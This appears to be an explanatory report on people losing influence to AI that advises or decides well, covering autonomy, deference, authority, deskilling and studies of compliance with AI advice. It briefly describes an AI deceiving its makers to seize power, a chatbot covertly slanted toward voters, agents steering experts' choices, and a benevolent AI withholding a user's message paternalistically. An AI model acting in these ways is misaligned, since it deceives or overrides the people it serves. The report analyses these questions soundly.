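# Loss of Human Influence to Superior AI in Voting, Careers and Relationships, and Whether a Benevolent AI Would Still Shape Society

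## What it means to lose influence to an AI that decides better

Loss of human influence to artificial intelligence (AI), a topic in AI ethics and governance, concerns how much say people keep over their own lives and their society once AI systems make or shape decisions that people used to make themselves. This section covers AI that chooses at least as well as the person would have and may aim at that person's good, whereas much writing on AI risk deals with systems that choose badly or pursue aims hostile to people.

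Suppose a hospital pharmacist named Ruth photographs her ballot on Monday and asks a chatbot how to vote on a public transport levy. On Wednesday she pastes in a job offer from another city and asks whether to accept it. On Saturday she describes six years with her partner, the last two unhappy, and asks whether to leave. Each time the chatbot gives a clear answer with reasons, and she follows it. If each answer is better than any she would have reached alone, it is an open question whether she has lost anything, and any loss may differ from one decision to the next.

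### Influence, agency and autonomy

Human influence is how much people's wants and judgements change what happens, in their own lives or in society. A rough test is whether the outcome would change if a want or judgement were different and everything else stayed the same. If Ruth would have followed the chatbot whatever she thought of the levy, her opinion had no influence on her vote, even though she cast it herself. Her wants may still have influenced it. If the chatbot first asked what she cared about and reasoned from there, it would have given a different answer to someone who cared about different things.

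Agency is the capacity to take effective means to one's ends. Autonomy is more demanding, because it means governing one's life by competent judgement and one's own values. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025), a philosophical study of AI decision support, sets out the two conditions on which most accounts agree. The first, competence, covers the capacities behind practical reasoning, such as memory, planning and self-control. The second, authenticity, requires that a person's motives and values are truly her own, and not the product of distortion or illegitimate outside influence.

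A person can lose capability, autonomy or influence and keep the others. Ruth could think carefully about the levy, vote by her own values, and then find that the city long ago handed its transport budget to an AI system that funds the same bus routes whatever voters want. She would still run her own affairs as capably as before and keep her autonomy, but she would have no influence over the buses.

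Or suppose that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a person's behalf, has handled her job applications for ten years. She judges offers shrewdly and gets the jobs she picks, but she can't put an application together when the agent is down. Her unaided agency has shrunk. That may not matter, because she achieves more with the agent than she ever did without it. Buijsman and colleagues take a similar view of a programmer who can no longer code as well alone but produces better code with help. They worry much more about people losing autonomy in decision-making and control over their values.

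People who lose competence also lose some of their ability to judge well. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which auditors who had worked mainly with audit support systems did audit tasks less well than others with similar experience. In another study they describe, students gave better feedback on each other's work with an AI tool, then wrote shorter and more generic comments once they lost it. The student result is weaker evidence. It suggests that the students had not learned the skill while using the tool, but the study did not look at long-term effects. If Ruth lost competence like this, she would still have her own values, and she would still get what she wanted for as long as the chatbot served them.

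A loss of authenticity is the hardest loss for the person affected to notice. After a year of conversations with a chatbot, Ruth might care more about salary and less about living near her mother because of how the chatbot framed her choices, and she might reject that change if she saw how it happened. She would still be competent and effective, and what happens would still depend on what she wants, but the problem would be how she came to want it. Friends and novels change people's values too, so a change in values doesn't by itself show a loss of authenticity.

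It also matters why Ruth follows the chatbot's answer. Deference means adopting another's judgement because it is theirs, without finding the reasons convincing. Ruth defers if she votes yes because the chatbot said yes and it is usually right, but not if she reads its case for the levy, checks it and comes to agree, even though her ballot is the same either way. Deference is often sensible, as when patients defer to surgeons, but it works best when people can tell when to stop. Buijsman and colleagues point out that radiologists learn the signs that a scanner is producing a bad image, whereas most AI systems give no such warning. At best, users know how reliable a system is in general, but they have little basis for judging whether it is wrong in a particular case.

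### Four roles in a decision

How much influence Ruth gives up depends on the AI's role. It can inform her, advise her, act as her delegate, or decide without anyone asking it to.

When she asks what the levy would cost a household like hers and who opposes it, the AI informs her. She still weighs the facts, chooses and votes, but she does not control which facts come up or in what order.

An AI adviser recommends a choice, but the person still makes it. Ruth can reject the advice or ask someone else. A small change in the wording of a question can turn informing into advising. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) built a typology around this difference in *LLMs as Oracles*. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind a chatbot, and an "oracle" is their term for an AI that people treat as an authority on subjective personal questions. Someone who asks for some options for the evening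 keeps the decision, while someone who asks for a plan gives it away. They draw the same line between asking which factors bear on fairness and asking whether a manager was unfair, and between having the AI polish a draft and having it decide what the message should say. They also apply it to interpreting other people's behaviour.

An AI delegate makes or carries out choices in a person's place. Current examples include OpenAI's "dots", personal agents introduced in September 2026. Each runs continuously on its own remote computer, and its user can set which actions it may perform alone, which need approval and which it may never take, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that a dot can, with permission, sign in to websites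 and make purchases, although the user confirms every payment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, likened using one to delegating work to an engineer or "a chief of staff", in a speech covered in CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. If Ruth set such an agent to look for jobs, she would decide its instructions and limits and could call it off, but she would probably never look at the forty vacancies it passed over.

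In the last role, the AI decides without Ruth having asked it anything. A hiring algorithm may reject her before any human reads her name. Buijsman and colleagues mention that case and the case of prisoners subject to automated parole decisions. Ruth still controls whatever the institution or the law leaves open to her, which may be an appeal or only the freedom to apply elsewhere. The line between this role and delegation is unclear, because a permission she gives once in a settings menu can cover many later acts that she never thinks about.

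Deference further blurs the distinction between an adviser and a delegate. If Ruth always follows an adviser, that adviser has a delegate's power over her choices without a delegate's list of permitted and forbidden actions.

### Better by what yardstick

In this report, a superior AI is one that would choose better than the person, by a stated measure, in a stated kind of decision. A system that reads X-rays better than Ruth's doctor may be no better than her sister at choosing a birthday present.

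Some decisions can be judged by a standard that doesn't depend on who makes them. A biopsy can show whether a diagnosis is correct, whatever the doctor, patient or machine believed. If an AI is right more often than the doctor, it is superior in a sense that the doctor has to accept. The levy is a mixed case. How much it will raise and how many people will ride the buses are factual questions, even if nobody knows the answers yet, but whether better buses are worth higher taxes depends on what a voter cares about. The job offer is also mixed, because her pay in five years can be forecast, but whether it makes up for living far from her mother depends on what she cares about.

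There may be no independent standard for deciding whom to marry or whether to leave. Researchers could measure whether the couple are still together in ten years, how happy each of them reports being, or whether Ruth endorses the choice when she looks back. But choosing among these measures is a large part of Ruth's decision, and an AI that excels at predicting her happiness has not shown that happiness is what she should go by. Her later endorsement doesn't settle the question either, since she may become someone who is glad of whichever choice she made. Cheng and colleagues make the related point that the answers to such questions depend on a person's values and on changing circumstances, so a single confident verdict often serves people badly, and they need to keep revising their view.

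An AI could still help with a failing relationship, and might even see it more clearly than the people in it. It might notice that every quarrel Ruth describes is about money, or predict what she will think in a year better than she can. But the claim that "the AI decides better" is incomplete until someone specifies the standard for "better", and for some choices that standard is up to the person choosing. This matters because people may hand over one decision after another on the grounds that the AI makes each one better.

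### Benevolent, obedient, harmless

A benevolent AI aims at the good of the people it affects and does not deceive them. It is easy to confuse with an obedient AI, which follows instructions, or a harmless AI, which does no damage. Obedience is related to what researchers call intent alignment, which means trying to do what the user intends. A system can be harmless by refusing every request.

Late on Saturday, Ruth tells her agent to accept a job offer, resign from the hospital and text her partner that their relationship is over. An obedient agent sends all three messages. A merely harmless one might decline and do nothing more. A benevolent one has a reason to suggest that she sleep on it, and to hold back the text if it is confident enough that she will regret it. Holding it back would be paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice for their own good.

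So benevolence does not guarantee influence. What an obedient agent does depends on what Ruth wants, whereas a benevolent one does what it judges to be good for her and may treat her wants only as evidence of that. Running her own life is arguably part of her good, so a benevolent AI would leave her room to do it. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, accepts something like this. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that the document setting out how Claude should behave calls for guidance that is honest and preserves the user's autonomy. Ruth would then keep some influence, but the AI would still judge how much room is good for her.

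Developers cannot assume their models will obey them either. CBS News reported that OpenAI withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, and that a safety executive said it "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within scope and authorization".

### How many people ask

OpenAI's ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to Mediasat. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* notes that Google counts a billion monthly users for its Gemini app and that Meta reported more than a billion for its assistant in autumn 2025. These figures can't be added together to get the total number of people using the assistants, because many people use more than one and the companies count over different periods.

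Chatbot use is far from universal, even in a rich country. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026, and one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In the same survey, 24% used a chatbot daily and 51% did not use one at all (Pew Research Center, *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*, 2026).

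It is harder to say how many people ask AI for decisions or personal advice, and the answer depends on what is counted. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier then picked out those in which people asked what they themselves should do, excluding requests for facts or general opinions. These made up only about 6% of the conversations, or roughly 38,000. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about work and career, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance. Voting was not one of the nine categories. Claude's users are not a representative sample, so the 6% figure can't be used to estimate how many of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users ask for such advice.

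The shares are much larger when we count people, because someone who asks about a hundred recipes and one divorce still counts as having asked about divorce.

| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Demographically balanced US survey sample | Used AI for financial advice or information in the past three months | 48% |
| 121 participants in an experiment on AI advice | Ask a chatbot about personal decisions at least a few times a week | 45% |
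| US users of AI companions | Used AI to explore career or education questions | 39% |
| US users of AI companions | Used AI to explore who or what to vote for | 11% |

The finance figure, from *AI Financial Advice* (2026), combines advice with information. The 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) were heavy users of chatbots, with 87% turning to them at least a few times a week in a year when half of US adults never did. The voting figure comes from a May 2026 survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University, and the career figure appears in the university's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*. Both cover only people who use AI for emotional or social purposes, so the shares among all adults are presumably lower. Even among these users, far fewer consult an AI about voting than about a career.

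The best evidence on what people ask AI to do comes from Cheng and colleagues, who used a language model to label tens of thousands of real prompts. When people asked about beliefs, such as what a text message meant or whether they were being unreasonable, more than 90% of the prompts asked the AI for a verdict. When they asked what to do, only about 45% asked it to choose, and the rest asked for options or likely consequences. The researchers also collected 140,834 messages that 52 Americans had sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Over that period, the share of prompts that treated the AI as an oracle rose steadily. The share asking for a decision grew, while the share asking for help in thinking through the options shrank. Among these users, the AI's role shifted from informing towards advising, but the sample is too small to represent the public, and the researchers selected only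 people who used chatbots on personal matters.

### Neither takeover nor misuse

Ruth's week had no culprit. The chatbot told her the truth as far as it could, its maker wanted her to be satisfied, and she chose to ask every question. In a hostile takeover, by contrast, an AI with its own aims deceives its makers and seizes power. In deliberate misuse, a person uses AI against other people, as when a campaign secretly instructs a chatbot to slant its answers to voters.

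The same can hold for a whole society. *Gradual disempowerment*, an article from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how people could lose control of economies and governments to AI systems that never seek power, because each firm or ministry that hands over a function does better than its rivals. Catching deceptive models or keeping capable ones away from criminals would not prevent such a handover, since somebody chose each step and was pleased with it. It is also less certain that the handover would be harmful. 80,000 Hours grants that some versions could look like a utopia, with people flourishing in a society run by benevolent AI systems. Its concern is a handover that happens unintentionally and that few people would endorse.

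The three cases are separate in principle, but one can lead to another. If millions of people take their answers from the same few systems, the companies that run those systems gain disproportionate influence over what people value and decide, as Cheng and colleagues warn. A later owner with worse intentions would inherit that influence.

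## The argument that people would hand over their decisions

Nobody would have to force Ruth to give up her decisions if she had good reason to give them up herself. Joshua Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that almost everyone will end up in that position. Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, imagines people living alongside an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do a wide range of human tasks on its own, and supposes that it acts in their best interests. The argument rests on four assumptions:

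1. People are autonomous, and losing that autonomy is a harm for which no reward can make up.
2. AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks.
3. People will hand over more decisions as AI improves, until deciding for oneself is irrational because it only leads to worse results.
4. Once machines make the important decisions, institutions will favour them and resist human ones.

Krook argues that this is not an alignment problem. Even if the AGI shared human values perfectly, people would have to either follow it and live better but unfree, or stay free and live worse.

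Krook argues largely through two comparisons. The first is to conservatorship, the American legal arrangement in which a judge puts a guardian in charge of someone who cannot manage their own affairs. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021. Her father controlled her money, work and daily schedule while she continued to tour the world. Krook expects an AGI to become the guardian of the whole human race, and to have a strong justification, because people really would make worse choices without it. The second comparison is to the "happy slave". In the 1850s, defenders of American slavery such as George Fitzhugh wrote that enslaved people were happy, as though food and shelter made up for their lack of freedom. Krook quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, replying that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy.

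Neither comparison quite fits. Krook needs to explain what is wrong with a happy life under kind control, but Douglass denied that the slaves were happy, so he leaves that question open. In Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, which Robert Sparrow has applied to AI, the wrong lies in the master's power, not in how the slave feels. Some of the anger about Spears concerned particular decisions, including an allegation that the arrangement forced contraception on her, so her case doesn't isolate what a person loses when a guardian decides well.

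The assumptions also conflict. If no reward can make up for lost autonomy, then it never becomes irrational to decide for oneself, whatever one gives up by refusing the AGI's help. Looking at one decision at a time reconciles them. Ruth loses almost no autonomy by letting a chatbot pick a restaurant. She loses a little by letting it pick a job, and may gain a lot. She can have good reason to hand over each decision and still regret how much autonomy she has lost in total.

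### Two jobs and one adviser

Suppose Ruth has two job offers, and one is better for her. On her own, she picks the better one 60% of the time. The adviser picks it 80% of the time. Their mistakes are independent, so knowing that one of them is wrong gives no clue about whether the other is.

| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth right | 48% | 12% |
| Ruth wrong | 32% | 8% |

They disagree in 44% of cases (32% plus 12%), and in those the adviser is right 73% of the time (0.32/0.44). So Ruth should switch whenever they disagree, which means she always takes the job the adviser picked. She will be right 80% of the time, and her own judgement will make no difference to where she works. Thinking it through can still give her some reassurance, because when the two agree they are right 86% of the time.

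If Ruth and the adviser tend to make the same mistakes, the adviser is right in more than 73% of their disagreements, and even if they never erred together it would still be right in two-thirds. In this set-up, Ruth should defer even to an adviser that is right 61% of the time, though Krook writes of a system infinitely more intelligent than the average person.

Ruth's judgement matters again if she knows when to trust it. Suppose she feels sure in one decision out of five, and is right 90% of the time when she does. In the rest she is right 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance, which keeps her overall record at 60%. She should now overrule the adviser whenever she feels sure and disagrees with it. This raises her success rate from 80% to 82%, and her judgement changes the outcome in about one decision in twenty. She keeps this small role only if her feeling of certainty is a good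 guide, and she loses it as the adviser improves. If the adviser is right 95% of the time, she should never overrule it, because she is right only 90% of the time even when she feels sure.

The case is different when Ruth knows something the adviser doesn't, such as that her prospective manager drove a friend out of another hospital. If she tells the adviser, it can take this into account and she goes back to following its advice, although her knowledge has now shaped that advice. If she only has an uneasy feeling from the interview that she can't put into words, she has to weigh it herself. People therefore have the most reason to make the final decision themselves where they know a lot that they couldn't tell an AI.

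*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) makes this a general rule. It recommends treating an AI's output as one reason among others rather than as a replacement for judgement, partly because this keeps people mentally engaged and slows the loss of expertise. The rule is sensible, but it protects Ruth's influence only when she has reasons of her own to weigh against the adviser's opinion. In the bare 60/80 case, weighing the two opinions correctly means siding with the adviser every time.

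Once she always sides with the adviser, she has in effect delegated her decisions to it. Philosophers who study deference with formal models treat deferring and delegating as nearly the same. *Deference Done Better* defines deferring to someone as preferring to base any decision on their opinions rather than one's own. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) draws on a related result that, under standard conditions, a person who would adopt an expert's probabilities on learning them would also be willing to let the expert decide.

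### The case for following

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential defence of doing what someone else says. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's. His answer, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), is that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following it than by working from those reasons directly. A guide that steers Ruth towards whichever hospital pays it a commission fails this test, because the commission gives her no reason to choose that hospital.

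Raz adds that a legitimate directive replaces the person's own weighing of the reasons it covers, rather than becoming one more reason to weigh. The job example shows why this makes sense, even though it sounds servile. If Ruth overruled the adviser in a quarter of their disagreements just because she felt like it, her success rate would drop from 80% to 75%.

Raz was mainly concerned with governments and law, but an AI adviser is more like a doctor, whose diagnosis gives a patient a reason to believe something, not an order. The philosopher Stephen Darwall argued for this distinction using the example of a financial adviser whose client would do better by following every instruction. A client who ignores them may be foolish, but she hasn't failed in a duty to the adviser, who has no standing to demand obedience. Raz's argument therefore shows at most that Ruth has a good reason to follow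 the chatbot, not that anyone has the right to make her follow it.

He also held that following an authority is justified only where getting the answer right matters more than deciding for oneself. The encyclopedia's examples are a team of government psychologists who could choose better friends for a man than he would, and a friend who knows which present your parent would like. In both cases it may be better to decide for oneself, even if the choice is worse. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) shows how hard this limit is to apply. A yacht club member who doesn't care about inflatable water toys loses nothing by letting the board decide whether to allow them in the marina. Someone who does care about making a decision must weigh a better result against the value of choosing, and there may be no common scale for the two. Deciding for oneself matters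 more with job offers than with the marina's rules, but less than with friends.

A blunter argument is that choosing has no value of its own. The Cosmos Institute's essay *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* discusses the "Claude Boys", a meme of late 2024 about teenagers who supposedly spent all day asking Anthropic's chatbot what to do. The original post was a joke, but hundreds of people online took up the role. The essay opposes this kind of deference, but first presents the case for it. People feel more for one identifiable victim than for thousands of statistical ones. Their moral intuitions evolved for life in small tribes, and they fail to coordinate on problems such as climate change. They don't even serve their own preferences well, since they overeat and try things that don't work. If an AI could correct all this and people reported being happier, then wanting to decide for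 oneself would be another bias, one that puts process ahead of results.

Whether it is a bias depends on what people want, and *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) offers some evidence on that. In the study, 50 people chose between pairs of shapes to win £10 or avoid losing it. The winning shape was random, so nobody could expect to be right more than half the time. They could pass each choice to an algorithm whose success rate and fee they knew. They kept the choice almost half the time when passing it on would have paid more, but passed it on only about 5% of the time when that would have paid less. This cost them around 70 pence per choice on average. Overconfidence did not explain it, and they seemed to know they were giving up money.

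People who knowingly pay for something are not obviously making a mistake, so the charge of bias looks weak. The experiment also counts against Krook's claim that autonomy is priceless, because people were more willing to delegate as the gain from doing so grew. But it used meaningless shapes and small sums, not career choices, and it doesn't show whether people would cling to their choices in the same way when a fluent chatbot offers reasons. By contrast, *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* reports that people who were ineffective at making decisions gave up their freedom of choice, even to coercive leaders, in return for economic security. If so, the people with the most to gain from a superior AI may be the most willing to hand over their decisions.

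### The case for thinking anyway

*Why Think for Yourself?* (Matheson 2022) starts from the same puzzle without mentioning AI. For almost any question, someone else is better placed to answer it. If the television cook Martha Stewart offers to make dessert, an amateur who wants it to be perfect should let her. Yet a life spent outsourcing nearly every question seems defective, even if the motive is a love of truth.

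Matheson's solution is that thinking has benefits besides reaching the right answer. One is understanding. A logic student can learn from her professor that a rule is valid, but she has to see why for herself. Another is being able to judge how new information affects a belief. Bill believes that butter is healthier than margarine because a reliable source told him so. When he hears that a batch of nutrition studies was badly flawed, he can't tell whether his belief depended on them. Ruth would have the same problem if the adviser picked a hospital for her and she later read that it was closing a department. People who try to work something out and fail may also learn some humility about their abilities.

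Matheson says explicitly that deferring to experts is still the best way to get the answer, and objects only to mere deference, in which a person takes the answer and never thinks about the question. Ruth could follow the adviser every time and also work through the offers herself. That would give her understanding, keep her in practice, and help her notice when the adviser had gone wrong. But it would not give her influence, because she would take the job the adviser recommended whatever she concluded.

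The Cosmos Institute goes further and holds that making choices, including mistaken ones, is part of a good life. Adolescents learn to decide partly by deciding badly. On this view, a life in which every problem is already solved is worse, even if every solution is correct. This is a claim about value, and it won't persuade a reader who cares only about results. The essay also replies that if an AI shapes people's preferences while satisfying them, their reports of satisfaction can't show that it served them well, which should trouble that reader too.

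People who refuse AI's help lose something too. The Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus made this the centre of a January 2026 lecture in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Vice-Chancellor's Colloquium on AI*. He expects people to use AI more and more to stay competitive, and notes that they gain the most when they use it for the high-level parts of their reasoning, by giving it broad goals and asking it what the alternatives are. At some point the resulting judgement is no longer theirs, and they lose their autonomy, living on "autocomplete for life". People who decline keep their own judgement but lose agency, meaning they become less and less effective at getting what they want. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025), an earlier and fuller version of the argument, adds that people who watch rivals pull ahead may lose faith in their own agency altogether.

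Koralus's solution to the dilemma is an AI that inquires jointly with users, as a good philosophical partner does, so that their views may change but remain their own. Whether anyone can build one is a design question. The dilemma is more serious in some parts of life than in others. If every other applicant for a hospital post has an AI-written application and a rehearsed interview, Ruth is at a disadvantage without AI help. She loses much less by deciding without it whether to leave her partner, because nobody is competing with her to decide faster.

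### What people keep when they defer to a doctor

People follow doctors' advice all their lives without becoming anyone's slave. A patient can choose her doctor, seek another opinion and refuse an operation, and the doctor has no say in how she votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reading of Raz in which deference is itself an exercise of autonomy, because a person reflects on her own limits and decides to suspend her judgement in certain cases. So the claim that no reward can make up for lost autonomy may hold for losing control over the direction of one's whole life, but it is false of particular decisions, which people often sensibly leave to others.

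The comparison with doctors is reassuring only to the extent that the same conditions apply to AI. Patients defer to doctors only about medicine, whereas the same chatbot will advise on an operation, a vote and a marriage. Doctors also have licences and track records that give people reason to trust them. Ruth can rationally follow her adviser only if she has reason to believe something like the 80% figure. That is difficult to check with job choices, because she never finds out how the job she turned down would have gone.

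### Which lost skills matter

In Krook's account, deskilling makes the handover hard to reverse. People deskill when they leave a task to a machine and lose the ability to do it themselves. They rely on the technology because it is efficient, lose the skill as a result, and then rely on the technology more. In the job example, suppose that Ruth's unaided success rate falls from 60% to 50% after years of following the adviser. The adviser is then right in 80% of their disagreements instead of 73%. Worse, she may no longer have good reason to feel sure in one case out of five, and those were the only cases in which her judgement counted.

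Krook's evidence is too weak to establish this mechanism. The largest study in the paper, which covers more than 160 countries, shows craft jobs disappearing as demand for skilled production workers fell. People lost the chance to learn the trade, but the study doesn't show individuals getting worse at something they could once do. Krook also cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. However, the workers judged their own effort, and a survey can't show whether the confidence or the drop in critical thinking came first. Buijsman and colleagues' example of auditors is more relevant, but auditing is a narrow skill.

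Many lost skills are also not worth regretting. Kwame Anthony Appiah (2025), in *The Age of De-Skilling*, observes that human capability lies in networks as well as in individuals. Nobody can make a pencil alone, because it takes foresters, miners, chemists and others, and people are far more capable because they depend on one another. It is hard to say when such dependence stops being beneficial. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) contrasts using a pocket calculator, which seems harmless, with letting a language model choose whom to date, which does not. It proposes that people should avoid losing "fundamental skills", an idea it takes from debates about the aims of education.

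Judging one's own life may well be such a skill, because people need it to decide what else to hand over. Ruth can forget long division and still notice that her calculator is broken, but if she forgets how to tell good advice from bad, she can't easily notice that she has lost that ability.

### When there is no right answer to find

Krook cites examination results to support the claim that AI will surpass people. For example, scores on US medical licensing questions rose from 50% for GPT-3 to 90% for GPT-4. The claim has held up well for AI capability in general, but examination questions have known correct answers. The figures of 60% and 80% make sense only if Ruth's choice has a correct answer too, which is true for her pay but perhaps not for her life as a whole.

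*AI as IA* (2025) describes a proposal by the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu for a moral adviser that works out what the user's own stated values imply, using more information than any human expert could process. The same approach could be used for choices about the user's own interests. This answers part of the worry, since such an adviser would give Ruth and her more ambitious sister different advice about the same job. It works less well if Ruth is torn between her career and her mother, because she then has no settled ranking to state, and working one out is the decision. Her judgement helps to make one answer right, rather than detecting an already right answer that the adviser could detect better.

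People are similarly uneasy about deferring to others on moral questions. Covaci (2019) points out that deferring to a professor about physics seems fine, but deferring to a reliable moral expert about whether capital punishment is wrong strikes people as odd. Ruth could trust the adviser on the cost of the transport levy and still hesitate to trust it on what she owes bus riders.

This narrows Krook's argument, but it still applies widely, because most big choices involve factual questions on which a superior AI could correct people. Even someone torn between two lives can be badly wrong about what either would be like.

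### Whether institutions would refuse human decisions

The last assumption is that institutions will come to resist human decisions, which would make it hard for people to stop handing over their decisions even if they wanted to. Competition gives this assumption some support. The forum essay *defeatism as disempowerment*, like 80,000 Hours, argues that companies and governments that don't adopt AI fall behind. A bank whose software predicts defaults better than its staff, for example, has an obvious reason to stop letting staff overrule it.

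Krook uses the self-driving car as an example. In a comparison of insurance claims, Waymo's driverless cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers, and some people already ask whether humans have a duty to stop driving. Krook then imagines a car that refuses to take its owner to a best friend's birthday party because it is raining. Bad drivers can kill other people, which is a strong reason to stop them from driving, but a person who takes the worse of two jobs mostly harms herself, and liberal societies have usually let people do that.

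Conservatorship law supports the same conclusion. Courts treat conservatorship as a last resort, and a judge has to find that the person cannot protect her own interests, not merely that someone else would manage them better. For an AGI to become humanity's legal conservator, courts and legislatures would have to replace that test of incapacity with a test of who would manage better. Even without a change in the law, employers and insurers could produce much of the same effect by charging more, or offering less, to people who insisted on deciding for themselves.

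## How far people already follow AI advice, and whether they notice

Krook predicts that people will hand over more decisions as AI improves. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many people already follow AI advice readily, sometimes even when it is arbitrary or wrong. They may not notice how much it influenced them, and they may end up better or worse off. For example, someone could take a job because a chatbot recommended it, believe she had decided for herself, and be happy there for years.

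### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin toss

On 27 October 2026, Anthropic researchers Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin published *How AI Agents Shape Experts' Judgment Calls*, a study of how far experts keep their independent judgement when an AI agent helps with a complex analysis. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 61 analysts took part, all with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. Fifty used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and eleven chose to work without an agent.

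Each analyst advised a fictional farmers' cooperative on whether to expand or end an advisory programme for its members. They had to choose between two reasonable options for each of four parts of the method: the measure of productivity, the way of comparing farms, the way of weighting the data, and whether to estimate the effect for every farm in the cooperative or only for those in the programme. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* lists the two measures of productivity as yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost. A coin toss decided which option the agent would favour, and the researchers did not tell the analysts this. The agent had to argue for its option without distorting the data, and to change its position if the evidence went against it.

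The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, when the figure would have been about 50% without the agent's influence. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports rates of 92% for the productivity measure, 90% for the weighting, 82% for the comparison method and 81% for the choice of farms.

The coin toss makes it possible to estimate how many choices depended on the agent. If no analyst picked an option just to oppose the agent, 86% agreement means that about 72% of the choices would have gone the other way had the coin landed differently. The other 28% would have stayed the same, and half of those matched the agent's option by chance.

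Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent made its case. They switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option but only 6% of the time when it agreed with them, so not many of them would have changed their minds anyway.

Deferring made sense for Ruth because her adviser was right more often than she was, but a coin toss carries no information about which method is better. Still, both options were defensible, so nobody became wrong by following the agent. An analyst who was convinced by a good argument for yield per hectare was not deferring at all, but she had heard a good argument for only one side. Obozrevatel reports the researchers' explanation that experts often start without a settled view and form one as they work. An agent that argues well for one option can pass on its assumptions before they have given the alternative much thought.

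The agent had less effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, against 36% when it favoured the alternative. By that stage the analysts had numerical results to compare with the cooperative's threshold, a productivity gain of 3–4%. With about 25 analysts on each side, the gap amounts to four or five people and could easily be chance. But the agent might also have influenced the recommendation indirectly, since the choice of method affects the result they compared with the threshold.

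The experiment covered only one task, according to UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI's position in 86% of cases*, and the researchers deliberately gave the agents strong preferences to measure the effect. The 86% therefore shows how far an agent with strong preferences can sway experts. The effect may be weaker in ordinary work, depending on the model, the expert's own views and how clearly defined the task is.

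### Advice about people's own lives

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied people with problems of their own, unlike the analysts, who had no personal stake in a made-up cooperative. The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran a randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Participants picked health, careers or relationships and discussed it for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was then among the most widely used. A control group talked to the same model about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had followed the advice.

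Of the participants who discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the AI's advice. So did 59.5% of those who chatted about hobbies, which makes the first figure less striking. Much of it may reflect how easy it is to act on some suggestion from a 20-minute conversation, or to say you did. The researchers did not observe whether people acted on the advice, and participants may have misremembered or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

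The trial found no clear sign that people were more careful when more was at risk. Luettgau and colleagues used a language model to rate how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming each piece of advice was. People reported following more than 60% of the advice the model rated as high-stakes. Among those who called their problem very severe, 62% followed the advice, the lowest rate for any level of severity. However, most participants brought fairly minor problems, so the trial provides little evidence about choices as big as leaving a partner of six years.

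Younger participants, religious believers and experienced chatbot users followed the advice more often, and people were also more likely to act on advice that surprised them. These are correlations, and the researchers don't know what explains them. The researchers randomly varied three things: how strongly the model's instructions stressed safety, whether the model gave actionable or general advice, and whether it had personal details about the participant. Only the personal details reliably made a difference, raising the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

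People may also follow more advice from an AI as they get used to it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another group's had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and the rest used a chatbot given neither. In every group, people became more inclined to take the chatbot's advice, by just under a tenth of a standard deviation per session. They also came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it.

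After the first session, both groups with personalised chatbots were less inclined to take the advice than the group without personalisation, the opposite of the effect in the British trial. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people recoil from a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. This can't fully explain the result, because the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers acknowledge that the wording of its instructions may explain the difference. Trials of political persuasion have also found only a small effect from tailoring arguments to the listener. The evidence that repeated use matters is better than the evidence that personal data does. However, every group in this study used a chatbot, so part of the change may come from spending five days thinking about one's relationships.

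### When the advice is wrong

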